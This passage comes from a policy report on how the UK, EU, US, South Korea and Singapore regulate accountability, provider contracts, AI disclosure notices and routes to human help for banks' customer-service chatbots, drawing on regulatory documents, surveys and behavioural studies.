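The comparison with call-centre staff fails when the model changes. A chatbot can suddenly start giving a different answer after an update that the manager may not know about, whereas call-centre staff do not all change their answer at once. The objection is therefore more convincing about unannounced changes than about the model's secrecy.

Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says that the question "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important as AI starts to act on people's behalf. The Mills Review asked firms whether the senior managers regime was sufficient for autonomous AI, according to CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services*. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous systems. The FCA has already made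 clear, in a reminder to firms using AI agents on 24 November, that the regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

### The FCA's examples of October 2026

The FCA published its good-practice examples on 19 October in response to criticism from Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised the authorities for waiting to see what AI would do. It recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need in order to answer for harm that AI causes.

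The publication covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping services running through disruption), according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The FCA found that firms were introducing AI faster than they were building controls for it. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the findings. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers.

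At the bank with the loan chatbot, accountability would be unclear if the chief operations officer and the head of retail banking each named the other as responsible. Oversight would be weak if a committee approved the chatbot at launch but never saw its error rate afterwards. The bank would be relying too much on its model provider if its only evidence of the chatbot's accuracy came from that provider.

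The examples add no rules, but they may still affect enforcement. LawFuel expects closer scrutiny of firms' AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples and have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers gave a similar warning and that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. Those companies did not necessarily break the law, but the number makes it harder for a senior manager to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

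It is less clear whether the FCA answered the committee's question about senior managers. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A manager cannot tell from an example of good chatbot testing at another firm whether 500 test questions would be enough at their own.

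The industry is divided about how much detail it wants. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response to the Mills Review from a body representing financial firms, reports that some members want examples based on realistic scenarios, while others fear that such examples would become rules in practice. Both groups have a point. A fixed number of test questions would suit few firms and would soon be out of date, but without any minimum, the first enforcement case will probably set the standard, and the manager in that case will not have known it in advance.

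### Responsibility in the other four jurisdictions

South Korea has the system most like Britain's. The other three rely more on the board as a whole or on guidance.

| | Who is responsible | Legal force | What can happen to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior managers with written statements | Law and rules | Fine or ban if the firm broke a rule and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
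| EU | The management body; banks must also write individual statements | Law, through national statutes | Fine or ban, depending on the country |
| US | Boards and management of banks; a designated supervisor for each line of a broker's business | Law and guidance for banks, rules for brokers | Fine or ban |
| South Korea | Each executive on the firm's responsibilities map | Law | Sanction, which the authorities can reduce or waive if the executive took considerable care |
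| Singapore | Senior managers in charge of core functions | Guidance | No direct penalty under the guidelines; MAS can ban people under separate law |

Korea introduced its responsibilities map after a failed attempt to punish a chief executive. Woori Bank had sold customers risky funds that lost much of their value, and the Financial Supervisory Service reprimanded Sohn Tae-seung, who had run the bank. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that cancelled the reprimand, because the law required firms to set up internal controls but did not let the authorities punish executives when staff failed to follow those controls.

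Parliament then amended the law on the governance of financial companies, with effect from July 2024. The chief executive must draw up a map that assigns each responsibility to one executive, without gaps or overlaps. Once the board has approved the map, the firm must submit it to the FSC. Each executive must check that the controls in their area are adequate and that staff follow them, fix any weaknesses, and report to the chief executive. Failing to do this is itself a breach. Banks had to submit their maps by January 2025, and smaller companies are following in stages until 2027.

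A Korean bank's chatbot could involve the executives responsible for lending, consumer protection and information technology. So the requirement for a single owner is useful only if the bank treats the chatbot as a separate responsibility. Otherwise, each executive could do their own checks correctly while nobody checks whether the chatbot's answers are true.

Singapore's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct took effect in September 2021. MAS expects firms to identify the senior managers in charge of core functions, make sure they are fit for the job, and hold them responsible for their staff and the business they run. It does not ordinarily expect firms with fewer than 50 people to follow the detailed guidance. Its new guidelines on AI add expectations for the board and senior management. In the draft issued for consultation in November 2025, the board and senior management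 were to set up the framework for managing AI risk, and firms with material exposure to AI were to have a cross-department committee.

EU law has traditionally placed responsibility on the management body, meaning the board and the top executives together. MiFID II makes this body accountable for how an investment firm is run, and ESMA said in its 2024 statement that members of the body should understand how their firm uses AI. A collective duty can let members blame one another. For banks, the EU has moved closer to the British model. Since January 2026, member states have had to require banks to write individual statements of duties for top managers and to map who reports to whom.

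The United States has no general regime of this kind for senior managers, but FINRA requires brokers to assign a qualified supervisor to each type of business. In its 2024 notice on generative AI, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply whether they build or buy a tool. Bank regulators hold the board and management mainly responsible, and can pursue individuals after a serious failure. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the OCC banned the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking in 2020, and he paid $17.5 million. American supervisors can act against an individual without a map of responsibilities, but they may spend years establishing who knew what.

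Other bodies have added general expectations. In a joint statement in May 2026 on the cyber risks of the most advanced AI, the British authorities said that boards and senior managers should understand those risks well enough to set strategic direction, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI*. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities across the major economies, has published 12 non-binding "sound practices" that firms should consider when adopting AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*).

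### Answering for a rented model

Financial supervisors in all five jurisdictions hold that a firm cannot outsource its responsibility. The MAS guidelines state this most broadly. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), firms are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The word "operate" covers a broker that pays a vendor to run the whole chatbot.

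British firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers, managing the risks and planning for failures. The American banking agencies said the same of banks in joint guidance in 2023. The state insurance commissioners' model bulletin applies the principle to AI and suggests that insurers seek audit rights and require suppliers to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The SEC proposed a rule in 2022 that would have made investment advisers vet the companies to which they outsource important work, but withdrew it in June 2025.

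This principle protects customers because they do not need to work out which company caused a mistake. It is harder on the firm, which is responsible for a model that someone else can alter. Suppose the imaginary bank tests its chatbot in January and finds that it reliably asks for a loan's signing date before answering. In June the provider replaces the model with a newer one that is better at most tasks but more likely to answer without asking. Although the bank has changed nothing, its chatbot starts wrongly telling customers with older loans that repayment is free.

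Firms try to manage this through their contracts, mainly with four kinds of terms:

- **Notice of changes.** Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model that stays the same until the provider retires it. The bank then needs enough notice to test the replacement. If it uses one model to write answers, another to search its documents and a third as a guardrail, and each lasts a year, it will face a forced change about every four months.
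- **Audit.** The bank may want to inspect the provider or see an independent auditor's report. Large providers prefer to supply reports because they cannot let thousands of customers in. An audit can show whether the provider protects data and controls who can alter the model, but it will not explain why the model invented an allowance.
- **Logs.** To investigate a wrong answer, the bank needs the question, the retrieved passages, the reply and the version of the model. It can record all of these itself if it runs the chatbot. If a vendor runs it, the contract must guarantee access. The bank will usually also want the provider to delete customers' data, so the contract has to specify who keeps what.
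- **Exit.** The bank needs time and help to move to another supplier. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If the search model changes, the bank must also convert its whole document library again, because different models represent the same passage with different numbers.

In the EU, some of these terms are compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' use of technology suppliers, and a language model rented over the internet fits its broad definition of a technology service. DORA makes the firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date, including through training.

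DORA requires every contract to describe the service, set service levels and include termination rights. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its performance, and must provide for inspection, audit and a transition period on exit. Whether a customer chatbot supports such a function is often debatable. A bank could reasonably argue that a help-desk chatbot does not because customers can still telephone, but that argument weakens as the bank closes branches and call centres.

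The EU's AI Act divides responsibility differently. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its work. If the imaginary bank builds a chatbot on another company's language model and launches it under its own brand, the bank is probably the chatbot's provider as well as its deployer, and the other company is the model's provider. If the bank buys a finished chatbot from a vendor, it is more likely to be only the deployer.

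The Act's heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A chatbot that only answers questions about charges is not high-risk, but the bank still benefits from the Act because the provider must give companies that build on the model documentation about its capabilities and limits. The European Commission can fine providers that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The bank's managers can check against this documentation, although it will not include how often the model misreads a loan agreement.

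Many British firms find suppliers hard to oversee. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said they had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, the most common governance problem, according to Wraight. Limited transparency was named by 34% as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. Oversight is probably hardest for small firms such as local brokers, which usually have to accept the provider's standard contract, whereas a large bank can negotiate its terms.

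### Critical providers and the balance of power

Contracts cannot deal with the risk that thousands of firms depend on the same few suppliers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that in such cases "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Wraight reports that 40% of the survey's respondents rate their dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

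The EU and the UK have responded by overseeing the most important suppliers directly. Under DORA, the three European authorities named 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, including the big cloud companies. One authority leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a provider refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the lead authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make firms stop using its services.

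The British regime gives the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA similar powers to investigate the four cloud suppliers that the Treasury has designated. They can publicly censure a supplier or restrict its work for financial firms, but cannot fine it. Under the older Bank Service Company Act, the American banking agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, although it is unclear whether renting out a language model counts.

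The EU's list, like the British one, includes no company whose main business is developing language models. The Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but so far the government has designated only cloud companies. But many firms rent their models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the British regime may still cover a cloud failure that takes a chatbot down, though not wrong answers from a chatbot that is still running.

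Critics conclude that a few model providers have power without matching duties. The providers decide when a model changes, what the customer may know about it and how much they will pay if it fails, while the bank and its senior managers answer to the supervisor. TheCityUK wants responsibilities divided clearly between the regulated firm and its AI provider. The Mills Review invited evidence on whether Big Tech's control of AI models could harm competition in finance, according to CMS.

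There are good arguments on the other side. Firms choose to use these models and can decline to offer one to customers if the provider's terms are poor. Providers do not know a bank's charges or see its loan agreements, so they are badly placed to prevent most of the errors that harm its customers. The trade body techUK, in a report that Wraight describes, argues that British finance does not need to own its technology as long as it has control and a choice of suppliers. A firm that wants more control can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own computers. It then decides when the model changes, but must pay to run and secure it.

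Making model providers liable for every wrong answer about a loan would therefore assign the duty to the wrong party. It would be more useful to require them to give licensed firms a minimum notice period before a model changes, keep the old version available while firms test the new one, and disclose known changes in its behaviour. Only the provider can do these things, and without them a senior manager's reasonable steps may be out of date within months.

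## Telling customers they are dealing with AI

The imaginary bank has room for a line or two of small text in its chat window. It could use the space to tell customers four different things:

1. A machine notice: "You are chatting with an AI assistant."
2. An accuracy warning: "Answers may contain mistakes."
3. A status notice: "We are authorised and regulated by the FCA." A general-purpose chatbot would need the opposite: "This service is not regulated, and you cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman."
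4. An explanation: "This answer comes from clause 8 of the 2024 loan terms."

People often call all four "transparency", although a firm can provide any one of them without the others. The customer who relied on the chatbot's answer when repaying a 2023 loan had probably guessed it was a machine, so the machine notice would have helped little. The explanation might have saved the customer £90, because it refers to terms that do not apply to their loan.

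| | Machine notice | Accuracy warning | Status notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required of the chatbot's provider, by the first interaction, since 2 August 2026 | No specific rule | Investment firms must name their supervisor before providing a service | For some automated decisions |
| UK | No specific rule; Consumer Duty applies | No specific rule; Consumer Duty applies | Firms must include it in letters and their electronic equivalents | For some automated decisions |
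| US | Required by some states, in some situations | No general rule | Brokers and advisers must give it in a short written summary | Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit |
| South Korea | Required of the firm, before use, since 22 January 2026 | No specific rule | Intermediaries must tell customers which firm they act for | For some automated decisions, on request |
| Singapore | Expected as part of general communication | No specific rule | Advisers must tell clients what they are licensed to do | Expected on request, for decisions about the customer |

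### The machine notice

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires that customers be told they are dealing with AI. Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that the article's duties now apply to providers and deployers. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the August 2026 start for this notice. It gave existing systems a few more months only for a separate duty, marking generated content so that other software can detect it.

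The provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. A bank that buys a finished chatbot can therefore usually leave this notice to the vendor. The notice must be clear, distinguishable and accessible to people with disabilities. A chat window can show it above the first reply, but a telephone bot has to speak it.

The Act does not require a notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. A bank could argue that a cartoon robot called LoanBot meets this test, but adding a one-sentence notice is easier than defending that argument. The sparkle icon that many apps use for AI features is not enough under the new EU guidelines (Friedman, 2026, *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*). The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The role the Act gives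 financial supervisors covers firms' high-risk systems, so in some countries a different authority may enforce the notice requirement.

The Act classes only listed uses as high-risk, and an ordinary service chatbot is not among them. In finance, the listed uses are mainly assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. If a bank let its chatbot collect an applicant's income and score the application, the scoring would be high-risk. The bank would then have to tell applicants that it uses the system, and explain the system's part in the decision to rejected applicants.

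South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer products or services based on generative AI to tell users in advance that the service uses it, and to label the output as AI-generated. This applies to a bank even if it rents the model. Inside a chat window, an on-screen notice or logo can meet both requirements. The Act does not require a notice for older scripted bots, which do not use generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the science ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends on 22 January 2027. That fine is trivial for a large bank, which probably has more to fear from bad publicity.

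No general federal law in the United States makes a bank identify its chatbot as a machine. The states that have acted use different triggers:

- California's 2019 law bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. A clear and conspicuous notice avoids liability.
- Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think the chatbot was human.
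- Utah requires a business to disclose the AI if a customer clearly asks. People in certain state-licensed occupations must disclose it from the start when the conversation is high-risk, which can include financial advice.

California also has a newer law on companion chatbots, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. A bank with customers in every state will probably find it simplest to show the notice to everyone.

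The federal ban on deception covers some of the remaining cases. A false impression is deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer does. The loan customer may act the same whether a person or a program quoted the charge, but someone in debt might agree to a repayment plan because the apparently human "Emma" seemed sympathetic.

Britain has no rule that a chatbot must identify itself, and in June 2026 the FCA repeated that it would not introduce new regulations for AI (FOW, 2026). The Consumer Duty requires firms to communicate in a way that retail customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Each firm must work out whether its customers need to be told that they are dealing with AI to understand its communications and make such decisions. A bank that gave its chatbot a human name and a photograph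 would have trouble justifying a decision not to tell them.

The FCA also expects firms to check whether their messages work. In September 2025 it surveyed 38 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies, about how they help customers understand. The FCA praised firms that tested communications before and after launch and used several sources to find out where customers struggle, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (2026) reports that the FCA also found unclear, inaccessible or unbalanced messages. In November 2026 the FCA told firms that plan to offer AI agents to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

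A European provider can comply with Article 50 by displaying a clear sentence that most customers ignore, but a British bank that did the same could still fall short of the Consumer Duty if it had evidence that customers misunderstood. The British rule is better targeted but harder to enforce, because a supervisor has to find out what customers understood instead of checking the screen. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks are enough as AI improves.

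Singapore relies on the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published in 2018. Under these principles, firms should proactively tell customers about their use of AI as part of general communication. A bank could do this with a paragraph on its website, without a notice in the chat itself. The principles are voluntary, and the MAS wrote them mainly with decisions about customers in mind. The draft of the new MAS guidelines, published in November 2025, listed transparency and explainability among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to a system's risk. In the final guidelines, the controls over each system's life cycle do not start until October 2028.

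### Warnings, status and explanations

None of the five jurisdictions has a general rule requiring financial chatbots to warn customers that they may make mistakes. Most chatbots include a warning anyway because it is easy to add and firms hope it will help them in a dispute, though it helps only to a limited extent.

Rules requiring licensed firms to disclose their regulatory status are older than chatbots. In the UK, firms must take reasonable care to include the line "Authorised and regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority" in letters to retail customers about regulated business and in the electronic equivalents, though it is debatable whether a chat reply counts as one. In the US, brokers and investment advisers must give retail customers a short summary that includes their registration with the SEC.

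These rules leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose users most need to know whether the service is regulated. A British company commits a crime if it falsely claims to be authorised, but generally not if it says nothing about its status. A customer could therefore ask a bank's chatbot and ChatGPT the same question and see a statement about regulation only from the bank, if at all.

Legal rights to an explanation mostly concern decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, so handing over a formula is not enough. British and Korean law give similar rights, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing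 credit. Under Singapore's FEAT principles, firms should explain on request which data they used and how it affected the decision.

A chatbot that misstates a charge has not decided anything about the customer, so these rights rarely apply. The Dutch ruling on bunq's chatbot reached the same conclusion. So no specific rule in the five jurisdictions requires the imaginary bank to show which clause the chatbot's answer came from.

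### What customers believe

The FCA has published two surveys on how well people understand their position. Neither asked about banks' own chatbots in particular.

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* surveyed 5,026 people who had at least a current or savings account. The research company Yonder ran the survey online in April 2026 for the Mills Review, using quotas to match respondents to the population on age, income-related measures such as housing, and other characteristics. Yonder asked what they could do if something went wrong after a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini advised them on investment options. Only 40% knew they had no formal route to redress, 39% did not know, and 21% chose a right they did not have.

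About 39% of people who already used AI for their finances gave the correct answer, almost the same share as everyone else. But these users, who are the most exposed to the risk, were wrong more often, with 41% claiming a right that did not exist and only 20% admitting that they did not know. The survey cannot show whether using AI made people overconfident or whether overconfident people are more likely to use it.

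Yonder also compared regular AI users who trusted AI to admit when it does not know something and to avoid misleading them (1,114 people) with those who did not (1,575). Among those who trusted it, 39% thought they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18% of the others. Customers who overestimate a chatbot's accuracy are thus also more likely to overestimate how well they are protected if it is wrong.

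On 24 July 2026, in a second, smaller survey, the FCA questioned 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 44% mistakenly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation from the ombudsman or the national compensation scheme, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what AI had told them.

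The 44% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points and covers would-be investors, not all young adults. It may also overstate the confusion. Banks are regulated, so any respondents who were thinking of their own bank's chatbot were not far wrong.

In the same survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Most young investors therefore already know what is in the standard accuracy warning. Far fewer understand which services are regulated, and general-purpose chatbots are not required to tell them.

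### Whether labels and warnings change behaviour

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) tested how telling customers they are talking to a bot affects sales. More than 6,200 customers of a financial technology company were randomly assigned to receive a loan offer by phone from a human or a voice bot. When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as much as experienced staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told were curt with the bot and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same system.

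That result explains why a company might hide the notice that customers are dealing with a machine, and is a good argument for making the notice compulsory. It does not show that the notice made customers better off. Some may have turned down a useful loan because they disliked machines, while others avoided debt they did not need. The calls also took place before millions of people had used ChatGPT, so the effect today could be much smaller.

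Telling customers they are dealing with a chatbot can help a firm when the chatbot fails. In *Trust me, I'm a bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that disclosure reduced trust when the service mattered a lot to the customer. They also found that customers were more inclined to stay with a company after a failed conversation if they had known they were talking to a bot.

Knowing that a machine wrote something does not necessarily make people more sceptical of its content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some saw a label saying an AI wrote the message, some saw a label saying a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the arguments changed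 opinions by about the same amount in all three groups. If the same is true of financial questions, a customer could read the notice that they are dealing with a machine, believe it, and still accept the chatbot's claim that repayment is free.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested whether disclaimers and other measures help people judge a language model's advice. They gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks. Participants answered alone, saw the model's advice, and could then change their answer. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some left the final answer for participants to work out. These measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. A disclaimer that makes people distrust every answer also makes them benefit less from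 the correct ones.

Warnings seem to work better when they concern a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. A less personal phrase, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. The method depends on the model being able to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and many models present guesses confidently, as the tests of hallucination rates showed.

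The bank could apply this using the checking model described earlier. Suppose again that 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. If a warning under every answer prompted one customer in ten to look at the loan agreement, 100 customers would check and find about 5 errors. At the detection and false-alarm rates measured by the KakaoBank researchers, the checker would flag 147 answers, including 42 of the wrong ones. If the bank put a specific warning on only those answers and half the customers checked, about 74 customers would find 21 errors. Both proportions of customers who check are guesses, but a bank could measure them by showing different warnings to different customers.

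Explanations have a similar weakness. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 308 participants relied more on a model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also provided sources. These results support showing customers the loan clause rather than letting the chatbot explain its answer. However, sources protect only customers who open them, and the chatbot Jake Moffatt used linked to the correct page without preventing the mistake.

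Research on status notices predates AI chatbots and is discouraging. Australian firms that give general advice must warn customers that it ignores their personal circumstances. In *Financial advice: Mind the gap* (2019), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission reported that nearly 40% of people who had seen this warning still believed the adviser had to take their circumstances into account. The warning describes a legal category, and customers don't think in those terms. "If this advice is wrong, nobody has to pay you back" would probably be clearer, but firms are unlikely to adopt that wording voluntarily.

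### The FCA's call for disclaimers

On 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked the providers of general-purpose chatbots to help. The speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that the aim is to help people understand the limits of what the models produce. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said the answer was to make the existing boundary clearer, not simply to expand the FCA's remit.

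The FCA can only ask, and it set no deadline, as EconoTimes notes. Its request for consistency is sensible, since companies can drop voluntary disclaimers at any time, as they have done in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive generations of models the same health questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Financial providers have a similar reason to drop their disclaimers, because a provider that keeps its own while rivals drop theirs may look less capable.

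The FCA's position is that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Gareth Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. If a chatbot's provider is giving regulated advice without permission, a disclaimer saying otherwise would not make the activity lawful. It would also mislead users by telling them that they lack protections the law may give them.

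A broader objection is that warnings shift the risk to customers. Adding "check important information" costs the provider almost nothing and doesn't make the chatbot more accurate, but it makes customers responsible for finding the errors. Many customers cannot do this. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension because an adviser is too expensive gains little from being told to consult a professional. In a related report, *Disclosure: Why it shouldn't be the default* (2019), the Australian commission and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, gathered evidence that financial disclosures and warnings often achieve less than supervisors expect and can backfire.

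The objection is strong when applied to accuracy warnings, especially those in firms' own chatbots. A bank knows its charges and can test its chatbot, so it is much better able than the customer to prevent wrong answers. Supervisors should not accept a warning as a substitute for preventing them. The FCA's own survey also supports the objection, since it found that most young investors already know that AI makes mistakes.

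The case against notices is weaker for those that tell customers whether a service is regulated. Customers cannot tell from a conversation whether an ombudsman would hear their complaint, and 60% of those Yonder surveyed did not know. A notice would not remove the risk, but it would make customers aware of it, and perhaps lead them to ask a regulated firm before making a large decision. The FCA would therefore do better to ask providers to show one specific sentence about redress when a conversation turns to a financial decision than to ask for another general reminder that AI can be wrong.

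The FCA could cheaply check whether the providers' disclaimers are working by repeating its July survey in a year. With samples of the same size, the share who think AI-generated financial information is regulated, 44% in July, would have to fall by more than about five percentage points for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

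## Getting through to a human

A warning to check an answer helps only if the customer can find someone to check it with. Suppose three customers write to the imaginary bank's chatbot one Friday evening, and it sends each of them a link to a help page. One does not recognise a £400 payment, another has lost their job and cannot make Monday's loan payment, and the third has just realised that the "police officer" on the phone was a thief and that £6,000 has left the account.

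A chatbot can harm all three by keeping them waiting, even if everything it says is true. Customers usually have a limited time to dispute a payment, a missed loan payment can lead to a fee and a mark on a credit record, and stolen money gets harder to recover with every hour.

### The CFPB's "doom loops"

The best-known official account of customers struggling to reach a human is *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) based partly on complaints from the public. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots, and an estimated 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB used the term "doom loop" for a chatbot that keeps repeating unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a member of staff.

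One credit card customer tried to pay on the due date, went round in circles with the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee and a damaged credit record. Another person received a demand for a debt they did not owe, and the chat kept telling them to log in to an account they had never had. A third customer complained that their dispute over a transaction never appeared on the bank's system, although a chat agent had promised to open it. A second agent admitted the mistake and made the same promise, and 48 hours later the customer was talking to a third agent. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were people or programs. If they were people, reaching a human had not resolved the dispute.

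Complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. The ones the bureau quoted date from June 2020 to January 2023, so most of them probably concern scripted bots. A language model would handle more ways of describing a problem, but it could also keep a customer talking longer without solving it. Some of the bureau's other evidence was weak. For example, the bureau suggested that firms might prefer automation because software is less likely to waive a fee, but the article it cited was about software that sets rents.

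The legal risk was more concrete. According to Katten's *Is your AI intelligent enough*, a law firm's summary, the bureau wanted chatbots to recognise when customers were exercising their legal rights. Several federal laws depend on this:

- Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer can report a wrong payment in speech or writing. The bank must normally investigate within ten business days, or credit the money provisionally if it needs longer.
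- Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector that receives a written dispute within 30 days of the customer getting its notice must stop collecting until it has verified the debt.
- The Fair Credit Billing Act protects credit card customers who send a written notice to the address the card issuer has chosen. A customer who spends an hour disputing a charge in a chat window may not have preserved this right.

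The CFPB's report said in a footnote that the report created no obligations and did not interpret any law. The bureau went further in October 2023, in an advisory opinion on large banks' duty to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. It said that banks could break the law by putting obstacles in the way of these requests, such as forcing customers to deal with a chatbot that does not understand them. In August 2024 the bureau announced plans for a rule that would let callers reach a person by pressing a single button, and for rules or guidance on ineffective chatbots.

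It had issued neither when the administration changed in January 2025. That May, the bureau's new leadership withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the advisory opinion. It also tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to court cases that continued into 2026. Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. The three acts remain in force and customers can sue under them, but a federal examiner is now much less likely to check whether a bank's chatbot recognises a dispute.

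The nearest American equivalent to a right to reach a person covers mortgages. A federal rule requires most companies that collect mortgage payments to assign staff to a borrower within 45 days of the borrower falling behind, and to make those staff available by telephone. State chatbot laws mostly require a notice, not a way to reach a person. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require some businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal for important automated decisions, but the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data banks hold. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would let customers ask for a transfer to a person in the United States.

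### The EU's right to human intervention

The strongest right to reach a human in the five jurisdictions comes from an EU law on financial contracts concluded at a distance, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). National laws based on it have applied since 19 June 2026. If a firm uses online tools to explain a product, a consumer who asks for human intervention before signing must get it. The preamble lists chatbots as an example of such tools and adds that the help should be free and available during the firm's business hours. The staff member must use the same language as the information the consumer received before the contract. In a dispute, the firm must prove that it complied.

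Once the contract is in place, the right to reach a human applies only "in justified cases". Examples in the preamble are a renewal, major difficulties for the customer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. Under the preamble, the request should also not put an undue burden on the firm, which gives firms room to refuse.

The right does not apply where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product before sale. The preamble lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance, and the consumer credit directive has such rules too. An EU customer with the loan in the earlier example therefore could not use the right to ask a person about the early-repayment charge. The right mainly helps with savings accounts, current accounts and new products that no sector law covers, which are seldom the products on which a wrong answer costs the most.

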